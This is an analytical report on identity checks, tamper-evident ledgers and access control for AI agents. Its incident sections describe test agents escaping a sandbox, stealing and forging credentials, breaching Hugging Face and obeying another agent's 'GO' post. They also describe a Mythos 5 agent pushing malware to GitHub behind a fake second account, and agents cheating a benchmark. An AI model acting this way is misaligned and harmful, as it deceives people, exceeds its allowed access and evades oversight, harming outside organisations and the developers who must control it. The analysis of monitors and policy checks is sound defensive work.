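A ledger would let outsiders detect whether the airline or the AI provider had edited its log of the disputed ticket. Carlson wants to use ledgers to publish which public key belongs to which party (axiom 7) and to record who used which AI components (axiom 10).

A ledger used as a directory of keys has to be current, because an out-of-date entry can let an impostor in. When it is used to record actions, it has to be complete, because an investigator can't follow a step that nobody wrote down.

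### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*. For each new entry $x_i$, the operator computes

$$h_i = H\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(x_i)\big)$$

so the latest hash depends on every entry so far. If the airline changes "Saturday" to "Friday" in the third entry, $h_3$ changes and so does every hash after it. Anyone who saved a later hash can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

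If nobody outside the airline has saved any of the hashes that follow an entry, the airline can alter that entry, recompute those hashes in seconds and present a chain with no visible fault. Checking a single entry in a hash chain is also cumbersome. To prove that the first of 1,048,576 entries is in the chain, the airline has to supply the hashes of all the others, about 34 megabytes.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

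A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much shorter. The operator hashes every entry, combines the results in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, the *root*. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries, here called $x_0$ to $x_6$:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | $a, b, c, d, e, f$ and $j$, the hashes of $x_0$ to $x_6$ |
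| Pairs | $g = H(a \| b)$, $\;h = H(c \| d)$, $\;i = H(e \| f)$ |
| Pairs of pairs | $k = H(g \| h)$, $\;l = H(i \| j)$ |
| Root | $r = H(k \| l)$ |

Suppose $x_3$ is the disputed purchase, and the AI provider has a copy of the root with the operator's signature. To prove that the purchase is in the log, the operator supplies just $c$, $g$ and $l$. The provider then:

1. hashes the purchase record to get $d$;
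2. computes $h = H(c \| d)$;
3. computes $k = H(g \| h)$;
4. computes $H(k \| l)$ and compares it with the signed root.

This is an *inclusion proof*. An altered record would give a different $d$ and therefore a different root. The standard also puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

The proof needs one hash per level, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. For 1,048,576 entries and hashes of 32 bytes,

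$$\log_2 1{,}048{,}576 = 20, \qquad 20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

and doubling the size of the log adds only 32 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the root, $k$, when the log had four entries. Now that the log has seven, the operator supplies $l$, and the auditor checks that $H(k \| l)$ equals the new root. If someone had altered one of the first four entries, the new tree would contain a different hash in place of $k$, and the check would fail. The proof is slightly longer for other sizes, but with 1,048,576 entries it never exceeds 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

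### Why someone has to keep checking

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs. It could show the traveller a tree with a ticket for Friday and show an auditor a tree with the same ticket for Saturday. Both trees would have valid signatures, and each would pass every consistency proof. The traveller and the auditor can discover the fraud only by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for a log of the same size prove that the operator cheated.

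*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the original standard, called its logs "untrusted" because comparing roots would expose a dishonest log. Version 2.0 instead tells users to treat each log as a trusted third party, because methods for exposing conflicting versions of a log are still in development. The mathematics is the same in both standards, but it works only if people exchange roots, and the standard doesn't assign anyone to do so.

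### Certificate Transparency

Hundreds of organisations can issue website certificates that browsers accept, and any of them could give a criminal one for the airline's address. Certificate Transparency makes such certificates public:

1. The issuer submits each new certificate to a log, along with the certificates that link it to an issuer the log accepts. This keeps out spam and shows who is to blame for a bad certificate.
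2. The operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time.
3. Browsers refuse certificates that have no timestamp.
4. The airline, or a service it hires, reads the new entries and looks for certificates the airline never requested.
5. Auditors request inclusion and consistency proofs.

The logs don't prevent wrongful certificates. The criminal's certificate works until the airline notices it and gets it revoked. It can even start working before it appears in the tree, because a browser needs only the timestamp. But the issuer can't hide its mistake and may lose browsers' trust. An operator that signs a timestamp and then leaves the certificate out of the tree creates evidence against itself, since anyone with that timestamp can demand an inclusion proof.

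Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism would work for any kind of data. An AI provider could log every key it issues to an agent, and the engineer could then watch the log for agents that someone else had registered in the engineer's name.

### One operator, a group or the public

A signed log has one operator. On a *permissioned ledger*, a fixed group of organisations each keep a copy and must agree on every addition. On a *public blockchain*, anyone can take part, and the rules make it very expensive to outvote the honest participants.

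| | Signed log with outside checks | Permissioned ledger | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The operator, who adds submissions that meet its rules | Members and parties they admit | Anyone who pays the fee |
| Whom users have to trust | The operator, unless outsiders compare roots | Enough members not to collude | Those who control most of the network's computing power or deposits |
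| Delay | Receipt at once, entry within a fixed time | Until members agree, often seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Cost | One service and the people who check it | Several organisations' servers, and agreed rules | A fee for each entry |
| Privacy | The operator can restrict readers, but then fewer people can check | Members can read entries | Anyone can read and copy entries |

Carlson's licensing scheme requires permissioned ledgers, because it has to keep out people without a licence. Carlson suggests that two thirds or all of the signatories to a set of AI safety principles might have to approve access. Even with a distributed ledger, the scheme would still need an authority to decide who may sign the principles.

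### Decentralized identifiers and revocation

A *decentralized identifier* (DID) is a name that its owner creates without applying to a registrar. It points to a public file, the DID document, which lists the owner's public keys. If the document is on a ledger, anyone can look up the current keys, and only someone with an authorized private key can change them.

A DID by itself shows only that the same key is in use again, because anyone can create any number of DIDs. Facts such as the name of an agent's principal come from verifiable credentials. A *revocation registry* lists credentials that their issuers have withdrawn. To check a booking agent, the airline looks up the agent's keys, verifies a fresh signature from the agent, verifies the issuer's signature on the credential, and consults the registry.

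In the October 2026 design by Budzyn and colleagues, a permissioned ledger holds the DID documents and revocation registries. Credentials stay with their holders, which keeps personal data off the ledger. If monitoring software flags an agent as hijacked, a smart contract replaces the agent's keys or deactivates its DID. Another rule revokes the credentials of any agent whose trust score falls too low. Either measure could stop a hijacked agent quickly, but a false alarm would lock out a legitimate one just as fast.

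Revocation takes effect only once the ledger's members agree on it, and Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a revoked agent might open new connections before then. If agreement took 15 seconds, an agent making ten requests a second could make 150 in that time. The gap is longer for a service that caches an agent's key, because the owner may have replaced the key since.

Carlson wanted the ledger to replace the certificate issuer, but Budzyn and colleagues use SPIFFE certificates to vouch for the DIDs. They write that the ledger isn't the root of trust, but agents get each other's long-term encryption keys from it, which makes it one in that part of the design. Their paper is theoretical, with no measurements or attacks, and they leave tests of delay and scalability for later.

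### AgentDID

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built such a system on a test network for Ethereum, a public blockchain. Each agent has an administrative key that can change its DID document and an operational key for everyday signatures. If a thief copies the operational key, the owner can use the administrative key to replace it.

Before giving an agent credentials, the issuer sends it a new prompt and checks the answer for a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the text that identifies the model. The issuer also tries the agent's tools and runs standard benchmarks.

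When two agents meet, one sends a random number and the other signs it along with its own credentials. Two more checks test the agent's current state. In a *readiness probe*, the agent might have to summarise a text, look up the date and hash the text before a deadline. In a *context check*, both agents hash their conversation so far and compare the results to see whether one has lost part of it.

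Xu and colleagues ran 100 registrations and report a delay of 15.37 seconds and an estimated cost of $0.88 per registration, based on average Ethereum prices. Checking an identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The full exchange took about 13.5 seconds, and that time hardly changed when 50 pairs of agents ran at once instead of one. Together, the 50 pairs completed 3.25 exchanges per second.

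This is encouraging, but 50 pairs is a small test for a paper about managing millions of agents. Registering a thousand copies of one agent separately would cost $880. A sub-agent that runs for ten seconds would finish before it was registered.

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that forgery is infeasible if the signatures and watermark are secure and the parties that register agents and issue credentials are honest. They didn't test the system against attackers. The proof is convincing for an attacker without the private key but much weaker for a dishonest agent with its own key. Such an agent could forward the readiness probe to a more capable agent and return its answer, much as a fake website relays a one-time code. It could also save the conversation and sign the correct hash while following hidden instructions from elsewhere. In the proof, a false report about context requires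 a forged signature or a hash collision, but this agent would need neither.

### AIAuditTrack

*AIAuditTrack* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on recording actions. A central authority approves each AI program's credentials and gives each task a number, which the programs pass along as they call one another. For every call, an entry on the Sui blockchain records the caller, the program it called, the task, the type of action, the time and a hash of the exchange. Both programs also keep a record of the call, so investigators can compare the two records.

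After an accident, investigators retrieve every entry with the same task number and trace the calls backwards. For the traveller's ticket, they could go from the airline's sales service to the booking agent and then to the search agent. The system also raises the risk rating of any program that dealt with the one at fault, directly or through others. This could warn the program's users early, but it could also penalise a program that only answered a routine request.

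Luo and colleagues tested tracing on small simulated networks, with some programs set to alter or omit their records. The system scored 100% on all six measures of identity checking and tracing. It also blocked four kinds of scripted attack: altering a credential, using someone else's, replaying an old one and presenting a revoked one. Luo and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made. If there were 20 of one kind and all failed, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. No attack involved a stolen private key or a corrupt central authority, which would be harder to detect.

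The evidence on capacity is weaker still. Luo and colleagues estimate that recording every request to ChatGPT would take about 139,000 entries per second, assuming 120 million daily users make 100 requests each. They compare this with a published peak of 15.5 million per second for Qubic, a different blockchain from the one they built on. They didn't measure their own system's limit, and they concede that frequent interactions may overload it.

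An operator could avoid most of this load by collecting a million actions in a Merkle tree and publishing only the root to the blockchain. This would cost about a dollar at a fee like the one in AgentDID, and anyone could check that the batch includes a given action with a 640-byte proof. The operator also couldn't easily show people different roots, because they would all read the same blockchain. But it could still alter or drop an action before publishing the root that covers it.

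### Whether ledgers are unhackable

Carlson lists "non-hackability" among the properties of distributed ledgers and calls a ledger's audit trail "hack-free", but also proposes calculating the probability of hacking a blockchain from the number of AGIs that have to agree on each step. The second description is better, since there would be nothing to calculate if hacking were impossible.

A small version of that calculation shows what distribution achieves. Suppose seven organisations run a permissioned ledger with a common type of agreement protocol, which stays reliable as long as no more than two of them are dishonest. If an attacker can take over each one with an invented probability of 0.1, independently, the chance of taking over at least three is

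$$1 - 0.9^7 - 7(0.1)(0.9^6) - 21(0.1^2)(0.9^5) \approx 0.026$$

compared with 0.1 for a single operator. But if all seven run the same software, and the attacker finds a serious flaw in it with probability 0.05, the total rises to about 0.074. As with authentication factors, a shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Carlson imagines 500 AGIs voting on whether to unlock the next generation of the technology. If they were all copies of one model, one successful manipulation might work on every one of them.

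Public blockchains have also failed in practice. In January 2019, a month before Carlson's draft, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported that someone had rewritten recent history on Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of Ethereum, and spent the same coins twice. Rewriting the history of a larger network costs far more. Calling a ledger "unhackable" is therefore wrong, but a well-run one makes it very unlikely that anyone will change an old entry unnoticed.

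### Accurate copies of false entries

The more serious problem for identity verification is that an entry can be false from the start. If an impostor uses a deepfake to enrol as a researcher, every copy of the ledger will list the impostor's key as the researcher's. A signature made with a stolen key is as valid as the owner's, so the ledger entry will be identical. And if an agent deletes a file without reporting it, the ledger will have no record of the deletion.

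If an impostor enrols under someone else's name, a public ledger entry gives the victim a chance to discover it and then see everything the impostor signed. This works well for an airline whose staff monitor certificate logs. To reach a researcher who has never heard of the ledger, the operator would also have to send a notice to an address it has already confirmed.

The owner of a stolen key can spot unfamiliar entries in the ledger, much like unfamiliar charges on a bank statement, and then replace the key. The ledger shows which entries came before the replacement but not when the theft happened, so a dishonest owner could disown a purchase by claiming that a thief made it.

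The best safeguard against missing entries is for services to refuse any action that comes without a log receipt, as browsers refuse certificates without a timestamp. An airline could apply this rule to purchases by agents. But the rule works only when another party has to accept the action, so it wouldn't stop an agent from copying files on an engineer's own laptop.

Carlson defends decentralised systems by arguing that they reduce forgery and bribery. A public log makes it harder to conceal what a bribed issuer has done. But in all three recent designs an issuer or central authority still decides which claims are true, because inspecting a passport or finding out who controls an agent has to happen outside the ledger.

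### Permanent records and erasure

European data protection law gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data. On a public blockchain, no single organisation can erase an entry. Even on a permissioned ledger, deleting an entry would normally invalidate the later hashes, which are designed to reveal such changes.

The usual solution is to keep the data elsewhere and put only its hash on the ledger. Luo and colleagues do this with credentials, storing a hash and the location of the full document. But a hash doesn't always hide its contents. There are only about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century, so an ordinary computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the one that matches. Adding a long, secret random number $s$ to the data $x$ prevents this:

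$$h = H(s \,\|\, x)$$

If the organisation later deletes both $s$ and $x$, nobody can work out the data from $h$.

An operator can do something similar with a Merkle tree by deleting an entry's text and keeping its hash. Proofs for the other entries still work. The airline could erase the record of a traveller's purchase without damaging the rest of the log, but it would lose the evidence it would need if the traveller later disputed the purchase. An organisation has to decide in advance how long it needs each kind of record.

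Hashing also doesn't hide who dealt with whom. If a traveller's agent contacts a cancer clinic's agent every Tuesday, someone reading the AIAuditTrack entries could guess that the traveller is having treatment, even though the entries contain no medical details. The traveller could use a different DID for every service, which would cost about $35 for 40 services at AgentDID's prices. That would protect privacy, but investigators could no longer follow the agent between services. Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

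### When an ordinary signed log is enough

The airline and the AI provider can settle what the agent ordered without a blockchain. Both could sign the date and price before the airline charges the card, and each keep a copy that the other can't alter. To show what the traveller asked for, the provider could log a hash of the conversation and regularly send the log's root to an outside auditor.

A shared ledger is more useful when several organisations have to write to it, none will let another run it, and the order of entries matters. For example, two agents might spend from the same $500 budget at different airlines. Each purchase looks valid by itself, so someone has to establish which came first. Even then, a payment service could establish the order if both airlines trusted it.

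A public blockchain is harder to justify for access control because its main advantage is letting strangers take part without permission, while Carlson's first axiom is meant to make people get permission. Publishing an occasional root there may still be worthwhile, because it is cheap and gives everyone the same version to check.

An ordinary signed log is enough for the overnight agent. The AI developer controls both the agent and the restricted model, so it can log every request and send an auditor the log's root hash each hour. The auditor can later detect changes without having seen the requests. If an entry from three in the morning shows that the agent's key signed a request to copy the model, the developer can be confident that nobody added the entry afterwards. The developer still has to find out whether the engineer, a thief or a malicious web page caused the agent to make the request.

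## When the credential is valid and the actor is wrong

At three in the morning, a request to copy the restricted model was signed with the overnight agent's key. There are at least four possible explanations. A thief may have copied the key and sent the request from another machine. The agent may have read a web page that told it to copy the model. It may have concluded on its own that a copy would help it finish the tests. Or another AI agent may have invented the "engineer" who started the overnight agent and opened an account in that name.

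The signature is valid in all four cases. Carlson's fourth premise, that whoever passes the check is the one who acts, holds even for an agent that exceeds its task on its own. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that whoever passes the check is the one who acts and does so as authorised. The table shows whether each of Carlson's tools, or attestation of the agent's software, would prevent each failure, reveal it afterwards or do neither.

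| What went wrong | More factors | Attestation | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the credential | Prevent it, unless the thief gets them all | Prevents use from unapproved machines | Reveals it, if the owner reads the entries |
| Outside text redirected the agent | Neither | Neither | Reveals the actions, but not what caused them |
| The agent exceeded its task | Neither | Neither | Reveals the actions it covers |
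| An agent invented a person | Neither | Neither, unless each account needs its own genuine phone | Neither, because the accounts look unrelated |

Having a person approve a specific action on a separate device could stop a redirected or overreaching agent, but only if the person notices that the action is wrong.

### Stolen and forged credentials

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out through flaws in an internal service, then searched other companies' systems for the answers.

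On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The agent confirmed that they gave write access to the platform, and it shared them with other agents, according to the technical report OpenAI published alongside its summary. Hugging Face's check correctly identified the credentials as genuine, but it couldn't show that someone other than their owners was using them.

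If Hugging Face had tied each credential to a private key on its owner's device, the 14 credentials would probably have been useless to anyone who found them. The breach might still have happened, because the agents also exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and might have been able to reach those through an account they had opened themselves. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, collected more credentials for Hugging Face's cloud and messaging systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

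Inside OpenAI, the agents went further and forged credentials. They obtained the key that the internal service used to sign administrator tokens, and the service accepted the tokens they made with it. Extra factors for administrators wouldn't have helped, because a service that receives a correctly signed token doesn't check the factors again. A log of every token the issuer had issued could have exposed the forgeries, provided the service checked it and the agents couldn't write to it.

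The Spanish case is much less well documented. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, publicised the first notification it had received of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026) reports that the agent logged in successfully, looked for weaknesses in the application by itself, and then changed personal data and opened invoices. The published accounts don't include where the login came from. A second factor might have stopped the agent if the attacker had stolen a password, but it would have made no difference if the attacker had registered as a customer.

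The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report* says that all of this comes from the affected organisation's own notification, which the agency is still reviewing. The agency hasn't named the organisation or the model. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* says that the agent "went rogue", but the agency describes a third party using an agent as a tool. If so, the agent was doing what its user wanted. The agency's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, is more concerned about speed, because an agent that gets an account or token with excessive permissions can enter several services before anyone notices.

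### The confused deputy

The confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, comes from a 1988 example by Norm Hardy. A compiler had permission to write to the directory where it recorded usage statistics, which also held the computer's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

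The computer correctly identified the compiler and its permission. The mistake was using that permission for the user's request. Hardy's remedy was to have users hand over a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would save the notes with the user's authority and the statistics with its own. A user who can't write to the billing file would then have no permission for it to hand over.

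Prompt injection does the same thing to an AI agent. Suppose the overnight agent opens a public bug report to find out why a test fails, and the report contains an instruction to send the test results to a certain address. The report's author can't read the results, but the agent can. Hardy's remedy is difficult to apply here because the model receives the engineer's instructions and the bug report as one stream of text. The compiler could identify which file name came from the user, but the agent's software has no reliable way to work out which sentence led the model to act.

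This makes prompt injection partly an identity problem. The service authenticates the agent, but nobody checks who wrote the text the agent reads. The engineer could sign each evening's instructions, and the agent's software could check the signature before passing them to the model. That would stop an impostor from sending instructions in the engineer's name. But the agent still has to read the unsigned bug report to do its job, and it might follow instructions in it.

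One of OpenAI's agents accepted a false authorization from another, without any outside attacker. In July the agents communicated through an improvised message board that required no login. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover that. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as permission to continue. Signed messages would have shown that the order came from another test agent, which had no power to approve anything. But they would have prevented the action only if a program outside the model had blocked actions that lacked valid approval. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

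### Agents that exceed their task

Hugging Face was dealing with intruders who had other people's credentials, but to OpenAI the same agents were its own, running where it had put them. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the internal service so that they could install software. From May, they also used it to leave each other messages, which OpenAI notes took no exploit. Because the credential was valid, a stricter login would still have admitted them.

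The agents seem to have gone outside the test mainly because they couldn't solve it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the hidden string by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check that, so the intrusion into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

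The agents also behaved very differently from one another. Some that found the board called the intrusion unethical and refused to join in. Some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. An identity check that only confirmed whether these were OpenAI's test agents would have treated them all alike.

A ledger would have added little, because OpenAI already had undisputed records. One of its teams saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the internal service as a message board, and they decided they didn't need to stop it.

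### Invented people on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test on simulated networks, with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

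In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, apparently mistaking the project for part of its task. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent created a second account to pose as another person endorsing the change. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent used the second account to vouch for it, planning to wait a few minutes before posting so that the endorsement would look independent. The project's maintainer refused the code.

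According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent got past GitHub's sign-up process, which was the identity check involved. AISI's summary doesn't describe that process, so it's hard to tell how much a stricter version would have achieved. More authentication factors wouldn't have helped, since the agent could have given every account its own password and key. Factors show that the party logging in is the one that opened the account, and here the agent had opened the accounts itself.

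The maintainer needed to know whether the two accounts belonged to two people. Requiring a personhood credential for each account would have forced the agent to borrow one from a human, but it would also have turned away honest contributors who don't have one. One agent was using several accounts, and agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A perfect ledger of sign-ups and posts would have shown neither fact. AISI could establish both because it had transcripts of what the agents did.

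Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These figures don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour, because the runs influenced one another through the abandoned accounts and most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. Some prompts also wrongly led agents to believe the task had no solution within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Willison finds the result unsurprising, given the open internet access and disabled filters. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

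### Shorter authority and withdrawal during a session

Since any valid credential might end up doing harm, one response is to limit how long it works. If a hijacked agent makes $\lambda$ requests per second and keeps its access for another $\tau$ seconds, it can make up to

$$N = \lambda \tau$$

requests. At ten per second, a token with an hour left allows 36,000 requests and one with five minutes left allows 3,000.

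This works well against a thief who has copied one token, but it does little against a hijacked agent still running on its approved machine, because the agent continues to pass the checks for renewing its credentials. It also fails if the attacker can issue tokens. Six days after OpenAI's agents stole the signing key, agents using a different model found the leftover key material and used it to make a new administrator token.

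A service can also withdraw access before a token expires. The *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile* (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets organisations send each other signed notices about sessions that are already open. For the overnight agent, it could work like this:

1. The developer's login server and its model service agree in advance to exchange notices about the agent.
2. A monitoring program concludes that someone has hijacked the agent and alerts the login server.
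3. The login server sends a signed notice to every service where the agent has a session. CAEP defines several kinds, including notices that a session has ended, a credential has changed or a device no longer meets security rules.
4. Each service verifies the signature and decides what to do, such as closing the session.

If detecting a problem takes 20 seconds and notifying the service takes another five, an agent making ten requests per second gets through 250 before it loses access. Both times are hypothetical, and 20 seconds is optimistic. CAEP only delivers the notice, so another system has to detect the problem, and the standard lets the service decide whether to act on the notice.

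Faster notice between companies might have helped in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation.

### Checks before each action

A *policy check* looks at what the agent is about to do. A program that the agent can't alter receives each proposed action $a$ and permits it only if

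$$\text{type}(a) \in R, \quad \text{dest}(a) \in D, \quad S + \text{cost}(a) \le L, \quad t < e$$

where $R$ is the set of permitted kinds of action, $D$ the permitted destinations, $S$ the amount already spent, $L$ the limit, $t$ the current time and $e$ the time the permission ends.

Suppose the overnight agent is allowed to run tests and read results, and to contact only the model service. The check then blocks both the request to copy the model and any attempt to send results to the address in the bug report, whether the cause is a thief, a web page or the agent's own reasoning. But if the bug report contains an instruction to leave a failed test out of the summary, the check won't stop the agent from following it, because the agent has permission for every action involved.

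Fixed rules can't cover every case, so some systems use a second model to judge actions. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which this model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they happen and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. Its usefulness also depends on how many harmless actions it flags. Because the reviewer is also a language model, an attacker who can mislead the agent with text may be able to mislead the reviewer too.

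OpenAI built a new test of how often agents compromise systems outside their task. The standing instructions and software controls that customers get could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100, compared with the lighter instructions OpenAI uses for research models. If the original rate were 5% (an invented figure), up to five in every 10,000 runs would still end in a compromise. The results are preliminary and come from the company whose agents caused the breach. They show that instructions can make an agent much less likely to misbehave, but don't stop an agent that misbehaves anyway.

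### Monitoring behaviour

Monitoring can catch harmful behaviour that the rules permit. OpenAI's monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a task. They weren't running on the July tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight, so an unfamiliar incident would be a harder test.

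At AISI, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

Staff also have to act on alerts. After the staff who saw the June alert let the run continue, OpenAI changed its rules for the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent sending ten requests per second could send 18,000 in that time. Automatic shutdown would be faster, and OpenAI eventually wants to use it for severe cases, but then every false alarm at that level would interrupt legitimate work.

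### Whether anyone needs to verify intent

Otsuka and colleagues list verifying an agent's intent among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes, and they argue that more engineering alone won't close them. They reason that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so proof of what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Cryptography has a more basic limit. If the overnight agent signs "I intend only to run the tests", the signature shows only that its key signed the sentence, and a hijacked agent could sign it too.

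The opposing view is that access control doesn't need to verify intent if it limits actions. Biometric Update reports that Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, sets out three requirements for agents that make purchases: a verifiable identity, clear limits on each transaction, and a real person who answers for every action and can withdraw the agent's authority. Intent is not among them. Organisations already manage people this way. A bank doesn't know what its tellers are thinking, but it can limit how much each may pay out without a second signature.

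This seems right when the agent never needs to take the harmful actions. It works less well when a harmful action looks the same as a useful one. GitHub lets strangers propose changes to code because open-source projects depend on their help, so permission to propose changes covers malware as well as repairs. In AISI's case, people had to read the code to tell the difference.

Limits also depend on the software that enforces them. OpenAI had set a simple limit, barring its agents from the internet, but they combined several previously unknown flaws to get around it. OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls. Shared weaknesses matter here too, because two controls that run on one compromised server can fail together.

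Some evidence of intent exists, but it falls well short of proof. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and then carried on, which a monitor could have noticed. AISI reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs and still can't be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Otsuka and colleagues are therefore probably right that no credential will ever verify intent, but many agents can be used without one that does. If a payment service enforces a $500 limit, a traveller can lose at most $500 to a booking agent, whatever the agent is trying to do. The restricted model is different because a single copy is enough to do the harm, and revoking the agent's key afterwards doesn't get the copy back. The overnight agent should have no permission to copy the model, and one engineer's login shouldn't be enough to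 grant it.

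## Identity checks on access to powerful AI models

An AI developer that wants to restrict a dangerous model has to control access by staff who maintain it, AI agents that work inside the company, and customers who send it prompts from outside. Closing an account can stop a customer who misuses the model, but not someone who has copied the weights.

### Two-person approval for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security against theft. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and giving fewer people access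 to the weights.

A hardware key makes it hard for an outsider to pose as one of those people, but a disloyal engineer already has one. *Two-person approval* therefore requires a colleague to agree before the system releases anything. For the restricted model, it could work like this:

1. The engineer writes a request $r$ that names the file, its destination and the time when access ends, then signs it with a hardware key.
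2. The storage system picks a second person from a short list and shows them its own summary of $r$.
3. The second person signs the same request with their own hardware key.
4. The system opens access only if

$$\text{Verify}(pk_1, r, s_1), \quad \text{Verify}(pk_2, r, s_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{owner}(pk_1) \ne \text{owner}(pk_2)$$

5. It records $r$ and both signatures in a log that neither person can edit.

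Without the last condition in step 4, an engineer with a spare key could approve their own request. The system also has to treat the overnight agent's key as the engineer's, or the engineer could have the agent sign as the second person.

Suppose 50 people can reach the weights, and each is willing to steal them with an invented probability of 0.001, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is

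$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

With two-person approval, a theft needs at least two willing people, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} - 50(0.001)(0.999^{49}) \approx 0.0012$$

or about forty times lower. Cutting the list from 50 people to 10 would reduce it further, to about 0.00004. But colleagues who approve requests without reading them bring back the shared event $c$ from the arithmetic of authentication factors, and shortening the list doesn't remove that risk.

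Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which helps even if both approvers are corrupt. If the limit were, for example, 10 megabytes per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 28 hours, which would give security staff time to notice.

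### Credentials for a laboratory's own agents

An agent inside a laboratory can use a model without access to the file that contains the model's weights, so when two people approve the agent's testing, their approval shouldn't also give the agent access to the weights.

OpenAI's controls were much weaker in the July incident, when its test agents shared one credential and stole a signing key. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It restarted its largest paused run on 28 August under new security requirements. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether each internal agent now has its own credential, how long that credential lasts or who can revoke it.

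OpenAI gives more detail about whether its models stay within limits. It built decoy targets around the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test involved in the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Even if OpenAI ran 100 independent tests, finding no attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also uses classifiers that monitor a model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorized.

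Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes how a customer's program can present an identity it already has, such as an AWS role, and receive a short-lived credential with limited permissions. Customers who still use API keys can link each one to a person or to a service account, according to Anthropic. Several users can share a service account's key, so it may again be unclear which of them sent a request. Anthropic could use the same tools for its own agents, but offering them to customers isn't evidence that it does.

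### How OpenAI verifies cyber customers

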